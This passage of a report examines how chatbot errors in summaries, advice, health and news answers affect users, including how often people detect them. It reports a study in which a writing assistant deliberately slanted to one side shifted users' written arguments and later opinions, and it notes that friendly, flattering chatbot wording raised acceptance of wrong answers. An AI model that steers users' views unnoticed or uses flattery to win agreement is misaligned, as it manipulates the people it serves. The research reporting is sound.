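One of the abstracts was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial found that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug was an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in this group. That sentence omits the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, which would matter to a parent hoping the drug would help a child lose weight. A fact-checker might still accept the sentence,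 since it could be true of the drug even though it goes beyond what this trial found.

The common advice to ask a chatbot for accuracy can make the problem worse, at least with some of these models. When the researchers asked the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 in ChatGPT-4o's summaries but fell from 31 to 24 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The measure is strict, so these figures are not the share of summaries that would mislead someone. For instance, it counts a change from "did not result in" to "does not", which will often be harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that broad statements are sometimes justified and can make science easier to understand. They judged only whether each conclusion went beyond the original, not whether it was true.

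Strictness doesn't explain why the models did worse than people, though. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles for which experts had already written summaries. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' would have, which is a little over twice as many. The experts were writing for doctors, and a university press office might have been less careful.

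All the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more faithful. However, most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralised more than the older ones.

### Ideas that turn out alike

The defence is strongest for brainstorming. If a chatbot suggests ten party themes and eight are dull, the user picks one of the other two. A recall benchmark measures nothing relevant to this, and the user can judge the result. Some requests for ideas do depend on facts. For example, a chatbot asked where to take the children might suggest a museum that has closed. The user will usually find out before leaving or on arrival.

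Another drawback of brainstorming with a chatbot is that it can make different people's work more alike, which no single user can see. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories that drew on those ideas as more creative on average, with the biggest gains among the less creative writers. But those stories were more like one another than the ones people had written alone.

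Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found the same pattern in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. In one of the tasks they analysed, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used ChatGPT independently chose the same name, Build-a-Breeze Castle. The name was a good one, and none of them had reason to suspect that anyone else had chosen it.

A chatbot can also influence what people think while it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat, Buschek and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. Because the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose, the experiment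 shows that such influence is possible but doesn't measure how much ordinary chatbots have.

Neither effect should count as an error in a hallucination rate. A toy's name isn't false just because nine people chose it, and an assistant can change someone's opinion using only true statements. Counting such effects as errors would make the word too vague to be useful. But they are still drawbacks, so a task isn't harmless just because it produces no false statements. Similar ideas matter little for a child's birthday party but a good deal to a company that wants its advertising to stand out. A change of opinion could matter to anyone, and a user who doesn't notice the influence can't choose to reject it.

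### The wrong measure and the size of the risk

The defence conflates the conclusion that recall benchmarks are the wrong measure for these tasks with the conclusion that the tasks carry little risk.

There is good evidence that a model that answers factual questions more accurately than another may not summarise or edit more accurately. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA but overgeneralised about twice as often when summarising medical abstracts. Even accuracy in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to accuracy in editing. In OpenAI's tests, o3's replies to everyday prompts were more than four times as likely to contain a major factual error as those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. Yet in Laban and colleagues' study, GPT-5 preserved more of the content than o3 after two edits (91.5% against 85.2%), but both preserved only about 48% after 20.

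A model's SimpleQA score can't show that its editing is either dangerous or safe, because the score would be the same whether its edits dropped no qualifiers or half of them. Judging the risk requires evidence about the edits themselves. That evidence is fairly reassuring for short texts, but much less so for long documents and for summaries of something the user hasn't read.

At least a third of the writing requests in OpenAI's 2025 study didn't start from the user's own text. Many of these, such as requests for birthday poems, need few facts or none. But when a draft needs specific facts and the chatbot doesn't look them up, it has to recall them. A model's score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, is therefore relevant to someone who asks for a legal brief with citations, but not to a tenant who wants an email shortened.

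## How often users notice and check errors

It is hard to measure how many chatbot mistakes users catch in daily life, but the evidence suggests that they miss most mistakes that aren't obvious at a glance. People rarely ask a chatbot for evidence, and in experiments they usually go along with its wrong answers. The defence of everyday use depends on users catching more errors than this, because it counts many mistakes as harmless on the assumption that users will notice and correct them.

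### From wrong answers to undetected ones

A mistake that the user notices costs only the time it takes to correct. If the user misses it, it goes into the email or the tax return. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that users notice and then correct or discard before relying on them, so

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In OpenAI's tests, 11.6% of gpt-5-main's replies to ordinary prompts contained a major error. If users caught the error in 80% of those replies, 2.3% of all replies would contain a major error they missed. If they caught it in 20%, the figure would be 9.3%. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 60% would reduce missed errors as much as halving the model's error rate.

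People notice some errors without checking, and they can miss an error even when they check. How often they check matters less than whether they choose to check the answers that are wrong. Suppose 6% of answers are wrong and someone checks 5% of all answers. If they choose at random, they can expect to catch at most 5% of the errors. If they check only wrong answers, they could catch more than 80%.

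Several things make users less likely to notice or check errors. Errors in fluent text don't stand out to readers who don't know the subject. People also tend to favour answers that confirm what they already believe, according to a study by Elsweiler and colleagues. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews that study and another in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident in their answers even when their accuracy was low. Several of them trusted the chatbot because what it wrote "sounded reasonable". Checking also takes effort, and almost 90% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

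### Reactions inside the conversation

Members of a Rutgers University panel, who shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, rarely questioned answers about politics, government and law. Only 19% of their conversations on these subjects contained any reaction to an answer, according to the university's *State of the Prompt*. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of these conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. They objected to an answer in 1.6%, according to the broadcaster Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*.

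These rates would be less worrying if the answers were nearly always right. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an October 2026 test of seven chatbots, in which 5.1% of answers to voters' questions contained a clear factual error. That is about three times the rate at which the Rutgers panel objected. But Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because of how the researchers accessed it. The researchers said they had compared both ways of accessing it and got similar results. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other five, including ChatGPT, averaged about 1.8%, close to the panel's rate of objection.

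So the low rate of objection doesn't prove that users missed many errors. A better reason for concern is that in 80% of disputes, users mostly asserted a view they already held instead of looking for evidence. That can expose a mistake about something they know, but it is little help with a fact they have just asked for. In one test that NPR saw, Claude gave Michigan voter registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A voter who doesn't know the deadline can't catch that mistake by comparing the answer with what they already believe.

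Across all subjects, users question chatbots more often than this. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections. A language model sorted the messages into four groups:

- *checking*, where the user asks for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- *challenging*, where the user disputes the answer or proposes a different one
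- *accepting*, where the user carries on without doing either
- messages that don't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which the researchers left out of their main rates.

Of the 368,644 pairs that remained, 28.7% contained a check or a challenge.

This is much higher than the Rutgers figures, but the two studies count different things. Biswas and Lin included an answer only if the user wrote back. That leaves out the last answer in each conversation, which may well be the one the user acts on, and all conversations with only one question. The conversations averaged five pairs each, so if each ended with one more answer, about one answer in six is missing. Much of the data also comes from chats that people chose to publish, and people are probably more likely to publish an argument with a chatbot than a routine question.

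Questioning was also uneven across conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth with the most questioning, in which users questioned at least 71% of answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a request for information, and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. These figures give the defence some support, since people were more likely to keep questioning answers when they needed facts than when they needed prose. But they don't show what share of answers people questioned for each type of request, and most conversations about facts fell outside the group.

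How often users question an answer also doesn't seem to depend very closely on its quality. In one of the collections, people questioned 20.1% of relevant answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. If they mainly questioned wrong answers, they would probably have questioned the older, weaker model more often. The comparison is rough because the two models had different users, and those using the newer model may have brought harder tasks.

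Users checked answers slightly more often when the answer contained a hedge such as "may be". The ratio of checks to acceptances was about 10% higher for these answers, after adjusting for topic, length and model. Confident wording had no clear effect on checking. This is evidence against the idea that a confident tone stops people from asking questions, at least in ordinary chats, though tone can still affect whether they believe the answer.

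Biswas and Lin's labels are reasonably good but not fully tested. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 89% of the check labels, 92% of the challenge labels and 81% of the acceptance labels. Nobody measured how many checks the labelling model missed. The labels also don't record whether a user who disputed an answer was right.

### Checks outside the chat

Chat logs can undercount how often users check answers, because people may verify a fact by searching the web or asking a friend rather than by asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that some of the users they counted as accepting an answer may have checked it elsewhere.

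Survey evidence supports the objection. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). The most common ways of verifying an answer were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and reading what other people had written about the subject. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Conversation logs therefore miss the methods people say they use most, and the 0.22% from Rutgers is far too low an estimate of how often people verify political answers.

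The survey is less clear about how often they do check. Only 39 people said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did, which leaves almost 95% in between. On a five-point scale of agreement, people averaged 3.41 when asked whether they often double-checked. But they also leaned slightly towards agreeing that they didn't check unless something seemed obviously false (3.12) and that they assumed answers were accurate until proven otherwise (3.10). Someone who checks only when an answer looks false will miss the plausible errors that make hallucinations a problem.

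People may also overestimate how well they spot mistakes. About 95% of those surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, yet 46% said they had rarely or never received a false answer in the previous 30 days. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model of that period, made a major error in 20.6% of its replies to ordinary prompts. At that rate, someone sending one such prompt a day would get about six replies with major errors in a month. The comparison is only suggestive, because some respondents used chatbots much less than that and a few may have counted six as "rarely".

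Clicks on source links are a more direct measure, but so far the evidence is small-scale. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine chatbots. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. These rates describe interactions in one small test, not the share of ChatGPT users who click on sources.

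The researchers had told the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, which should have made them more careful than someone asking a question at home. But the students had no personal reason to care about the answers. One question was why leaves change colour in autumn, and many people would feel able to judge the answer without opening a link.

### Checking only what matters

The defence would hold if people checked the medicine question, even if they skipped the one about autumn leaves. Warren and colleagues found signs that people make this distinction. When they asked how important it was to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% rated it important for health advice and 77% for legal matters, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. They then showed 5,151 people sample answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were sceptical of the medical answers whether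 or not they came with a confidence rating or sources.

It is less certain that this concern leads people to check. When people selected their reasons for double-checking from a list, with multiple answers allowed, 38.9% chose that the subject was important or high-stakes, and 52.2% chose wanting to be accurate before sharing the information with others. The question was about motives, so it doesn't measure the share of medical or legal answers that people verify.

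Being sceptical of every answer on a subject also doesn't help users tell which ones are right. A patient who distrusts all medical answers equally may ignore good advice as often as bad. To follow only the good advice, the patient has to find out which answers are right.

A confidence rating could help users notice errors, but people disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A user who believes this would scrutinize a confident wrong answer less than one with no rating.

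### Whether people catch the wrong answers

Experiments can directly measure how often users notice errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania let people consult a chatbot while answering reasoning and knowledge questions. In the 359-person experiment that Futurism described in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

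People rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers, but they also rejected 7.3% of the right ones. Presumably, they would have rejected some of the wrong answers even if those answers had been right. If people reject 7.3% of answers regardless of quality, they rejected only about 13% of the wrong answers for reasons related to the errors.

It is easier to see how little protection this gives by applying the same rates to a chatbot that is wrong 12% of the time:

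| Out of 1,000 answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Given by the chatbot | 880 | 120 |
| Rejected by the user | 64 | 24 |
| Accepted by the user | 816 | 96 |

Of the 912 answers that users accept, 10.5% are wrong, compared with 12% of all the answers they judge. Most of the answers they reject are right.

People may notice errors more or less often in everyday use than in experiments. They may think harder about their own tax return than about a researcher's puzzle, and they may know more about it. But they also ask chatbots about things they don't know, and an experiment that asks them to answer questions gives them a reason to consider whether the answer is correct, which they may not have in everyday use.

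Yazan and colleagues tested whether users catch a chatbot's errors when they can look things up. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers could see outside checks that don't appear in chat logs.

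People still relied on wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitude toward chatbots, and less on the answer itself. This is a poor way to find errors, because some people spent time confirming right answers by checking every time, while others never saw a need to check and accepted wrong ones. All six questions were trivia, however, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who never check trivia would check a drug dose.

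Participants also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was friendly. Half of them saw a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the others saw a neutral version that gave the same facts and differed only in style. Knowing more about chatbots helped people answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

People who checked answers with another AI source tended to get more right, but people who checked on ordinary websites did not. This may be partly because the researchers wrote the questions so that sources would conflict or mislead. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus rather than a single animal. A quick search on deadly animals could easily seem to confirm the mistake.

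Other research has found mixed results when people check less. In one experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite, people answering medical questions with an AI system did less fact-checking and got more answers wrong than people without one. In another, people who used ChatGPT to choose between several options visited fewer websites than those who used Google, but chose just as well. Skipping checks does little harm when the chatbot is right, so the second result is reassuring only for tasks that chatbots usually get right.

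### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

In Chatterji and colleagues' study, ChatGPT users seemed more satisfied with information and advice than with the things it produced for them. The ratings were based on users' next messages, and people complain only about faults they have noticed, so the ratings are weak evidence that ChatGPT's factual answers are at least as good as its drafts and code.

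Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT fails at 20% of requests for a product, such as code or a letter, and at 20% of questions. Suppose also that users notice 80% of the failed products, because the code won't run or the letter has the wrong tone, but only 20% of the failed answers. They would then have reason to complain about 16% of the products and 4% of the answers. Even if the answers failed twice as often as the products, users would complain about them only half as much. A difference in how often users notice errors could therefore produce a difference in satisfaction like the one in OpenAI's data.

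In Ouyang and Narechania's small study of references, students gave most of the nine chatbots more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, and their ratings stayed high even for chatbots with less accurate references. Qwen's references, for instance, scored 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. In a larger comparison described by Yazan and colleagues, people were more satisfied with Bing Chat than with Microsoft's ordinary search engine on all 24 tasks, and felt they had done better, but their performance was no different.

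Satisfaction is worth measuring, because people who used Bing Chat spent less time and effort, and that is a good reason to prefer it. To learn about accuracy, researchers would have to ask people again weeks later, after they had heard back from the tax office or tried to fit the part they ordered.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Even a careful person has reason to skip some checks. Suppose finding the notice period for a tenancy takes ten minutes by searching and one minute with a chatbot. If the chatbot's answer links to the right paragraph of an official guide, the user can check it in two minutes and still save seven. If the only way to check is to repeat the search, the job takes eleven minutes instead of ten, so the user has to choose between relying on an unchecked answer and giving up the time saved.

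Summaries are among the hardest outputs to check, because the user has to read the original to be sure that nothing important is missing. Some failures in code are much easier to notice. A programmer may need hours to write a program but only seconds to see that it won't run. In legal research, a lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but has to read the decision to learn whether the chatbot has described it correctly.

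Whether a check is worth the trouble also depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check will reveal it, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *v* the cost of the check, then checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *v*

The table gives the smallest loss that would justify a check, assuming that a check reveals 80% of mistakes. It measures everything in time.

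| Chance the answer is wrong | Two-minute check | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 5% | 50 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 1% | about 4 hours | about 21 hours |

By this calculation, most everyday answers aren't worth checking. A wrong opening time for a shop might waste half an hour, which doesn't justify a ten-minute check even if one answer in ten is wrong. Missing an appeal deadline could lose the user much more than 21 hours, so the deadline is worth checking at every error rate in the table. But a ten-minute check uses up the nine minutes the chatbot saved, so users may gain no time on the questions where accuracy matters most.

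Users can save effort by checking one claim instead of the whole reply. A typical reply from gpt-5-main made about 6.5 factual claims, and a tenant who needs only the notice period can ignore the other five or six. Chatbots can also make checking easier by showing where a claim comes from. Several people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant passage from a source next to the claim, so that they wouldn't have to search for it. One admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush.

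That kind of help was rare in the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied. About 32% of relevant answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The real gap between these figures is smaller, because the program that looked for such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time, and the saved copies of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations may omit sources that users saw on screen. But an answer that mentions "official guidance" without a link can sound as if someone has already checked it, even though the user still has to do the full ten-minute search.

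As models improve, checking an answer becomes less worthwhile because it is less likely to reveal a mistake. If users then check less, they lose some of the benefit of the improvement. Suppose a model's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, but users who once caught 60% of its errors now catch only 10%. The share of answers with an undetected error falls from 4% to 1.8%, a drop of just over half, even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors.

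## Questions where a wrong answer is costly

An undetected error in a drug dose could put someone in hospital, while one in a party invitation may do no harm. A person's expected loss is the chance of an undetected error in each task multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all their tasks. A few serious questions can make up most of that loss, even if the chatbot handles everything else well.

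The table illustrates this with invented numbers for someone who sends a chatbot 1,000 messages. It measures every loss in time.

| Kind of request | Messages | Undetected errors | Cost of each error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and conversation | 700 | 2% | 5 minutes | about 1 hour |
| Everyday facts | 290 | 5% | 30 minutes | about 7 hours |
| Health, tax and legal decisions | 10 | 5% | 50 hours | 25 hours |

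The ten serious questions are 1% of the messages but account for about 75% of the expected loss. Overall, 2.9% of replies contain an undetected error. A new model that halved the errors in the first two rows would cut that average to about 1.5% but reduce the expected loss by only an eighth. If it instead halved the errors on the ten serious questions, the expected loss would fall by more than a third, while the average would stay at about 2.9%.

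A risk that is tiny for each person can also add up to a lot of harm worldwide. If one ChatGPT reply in a million led to serious harm, the 2.6 billion messages users sent each day in June 2025 would have led to 2,600 cases a day, or about 950,000 a year. With 700 million weekly users, that is roughly one user in 740 each year. The total might matter more to a health minister, and the individual risk to someone deciding whether to ask a question. Neither figure shows whether people would have come to less harm by searching the web or asking a friend.

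### Capable models, struggling users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led by the University of Oxford, that compared chatbots with people's usual sources of health information. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

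The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one.

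The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. If 33% of the chatbot users' answers included one, for example, about 46% of the control group's would. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Across all the groups, 43% of those choices were right, compared with 56.3% for the models on their own.

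Part of the loss occurred because users didn't give the models all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the important information. In nine of those, the user never added more symptoms. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress-related, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

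The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss came after the model had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This fits evidence from other experiments that people have trouble telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

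#### Why the medical benchmark missed this

In this trial, a benchmark made chatbots look safer than they were, whereas the defence of everyday use assumes that benchmarks make them look riskier. The benchmark was MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer to the matching scenario. The MedQA scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios users found hard.

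An exam question presents the relevant facts in one paragraph, and the model only has to choose an answer. It leaves out describing the problem and deciding which advice to follow, the two steps where the trial's participants had trouble. SimpleQA, however, exaggerates error rates because its makers kept only questions that models had got wrong. A benchmark can therefore understate or overstate error rates, depending on how it differs from real use.

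When another language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rate for real people. Its results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

#### How far the trial applies today

A participant could fail to name a relevant condition because they asked a poor question, got an incomplete answer or ignored a good one, so the results don't mean that chatbots gave false medical information two-thirds of the time. These failures wouldn't necessarily count as hallucinations, but any of them could leave a sick person worse off.

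The participants weren't ill, and they received £2.25 each. People with real symptoms might take more care and describe them better, since they can feel them, or they might panic. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, and the chatbots might have done better or worse on rare ones.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better. OpenAI has since reported large reductions in wrong claims on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but those tests cover only the prompt and the reply. They don't measure whether a real user would mention every important symptom or follow the advice.

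The groups in the trial did about equally well at deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient than naming the condition. People in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were. The trial therefore doesn't show that people should avoid chatbots for every health decision. Bean and colleagues write on the project's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment, but that is a fair summary only of the results for naming conditions.

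### What people use health answers for

Many Americans use chatbots for the same two tasks that the trial's participants had to do. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. A quarter of the adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Pew listed eight health purposes, and 34% used chatbots for at least one, so more than two in five of these users had asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor.

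Advice about whether to see a doctor is risky to get wrong because one mistake can do far more harm than the other. A patient with a harmless headache loses an afternoon and perhaps some money if a chatbot encourages them to see a doctor, but a patient with a bleed around the brain could die if it encourages them to rest.

Other common uses are probably safer. About 22% of adults used chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% to understand lab results. In both cases a professional has already supplied the most important information, and the patient can usually ask that professional questions. A chatbot can still misinterpret a result, but the user doesn't have to decide which symptoms to mention.

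Of the health users, 95% found the answers at least somewhat helpful, and 47% found them very or extremely helpful. Far fewer seem to consider them very accurate. In another Pew survey, which Healthcare Dive covered in April 2026, only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, compared with 65% of those who got it from doctors and other providers. This gives the defence some support, because people who treat an answer as a starting point have a reason to check it before they act.

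Most people have sources of health information besides chatbots. According to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, 85% of American adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, compared with 60% from major health websites, 36% from social media and 22% from chatbots. Nearly three-quarters used three or more of the sources Pew asked about. A chatbot's wrong answer does less harm if a doctor later corrects it, though in some emergencies that would be too late.

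For others the chatbot may replace a doctor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a survey by West Health and Gallup in which more than half of respondents said they used AI before or after seeing a doctor. But among people who had used it for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% said they couldn't. For patients who can't afford a doctor, it is fairer to compare the chatbot with a web search or doing nothing. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did no better than those who used their usual sources.

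### Nearly half of news answers had a significant problem

News is another subject on which people ask chatbots for facts they can't easily judge. The European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC organised one of the largest tests, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

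This share includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. The journalists judged each answer on its accuracy, its sources, the context it gave, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added a slant that its source didn't have. They rated a problem as significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant a mistake that could materially mislead a reader. Smaller inaccuracies counted as "some issues". When "some issues" ratings are included, 81% of answers had a problem of some kind.

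| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sources | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

The 20% for accuracy is the closest of these figures to a response-level error rate, because an answer with poor sourcing, such as a broken link, can still be true. Poor sourcing can also mislead people, and it makes false statements harder to check. Sourcing explains why Gemini did worse overall. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

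ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o at the time, so the journalists' results for ChatGPT can be compared with OpenAI's own. OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's replies to ordinary prompts, and the journalists found significant inaccuracies in about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers. The questions, graders and definitions all differed, so the close match may be partly luck, but it is some evidence that the journalists did not grade unusually harshly.

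The researchers took 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as who the Pope was and how the fires in Los Angeles had started, without considering their difficulty. However, they added a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. This may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in how chatbots treat their journalism, although they didn't know which chatbot had written each answer.

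Error rates varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% for the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar. Chatbots often gave outdated information. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope in some answers, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

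#### Whether the news results have improved

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The first test used paid versions of some chatbots, so the improvement might have been larger if the second had too. But the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for chatbots, and the tests covered only 362 and 237 answers.

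According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. However, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

Other tests from 2026 give very different rates. In May, the startup Forum AI published the results of putting more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The October test of voters' questions that NPR described found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers. The two tests used different questions and different sets of chatbots, and Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model.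 The October figure also covers only "clear" errors, while Forum AI's covers any factual error, so comparing the two can't show whether chatbots improved between May and October.

To test consistency, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right and that the chatbots resisted well-established false claims. But several chatbots gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong one on others. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, about two months after Andy Burnham replaced him.

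One of Gemini's mistakes shows how a wrong number can look well supported. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. A reader who checked the subtraction would have found it correct, but the result of 12,210 still included the people who had arrived on 1 August.

Such errors reach a growing but limited audience. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% the year before, but only 1% called them their main source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of respondents always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. In the UK, 21% of adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month, according to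 Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026).

### Chatbots compared with web search

Web searches turn up errors too, so a high error rate for chatbots doesn't by itself show that they leave people worse informed than searching would. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this directly in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025). They recruited 2,858 people in the UK for a series of randomised trials. Of these, 1,147 took part in the comparison with search, and the rest in tests of different instructions to the chatbot.

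Participants first rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones about equally in both groups. People with chatbots finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for the other group. Instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive, or to support whatever the user already believed, made no detectable difference to what people learned.

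The trial found little difference between chatbots and search, but its estimate was too imprecise to show that they are equally effective. On the researchers' statistical scale, the effect of doing research was 0.26, and the difference between the two methods was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the range extends well beyond that both ways.

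Even so, this is some of the better evidence for the defence. The participants asked about facts, the use that recall benchmarks make look most dangerous, and the models had no web access. Many of the answers may have contained mistakes, but people still ended up better informed than before, by about as much as those who searched. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reasonably concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but still advises people to check other sources.

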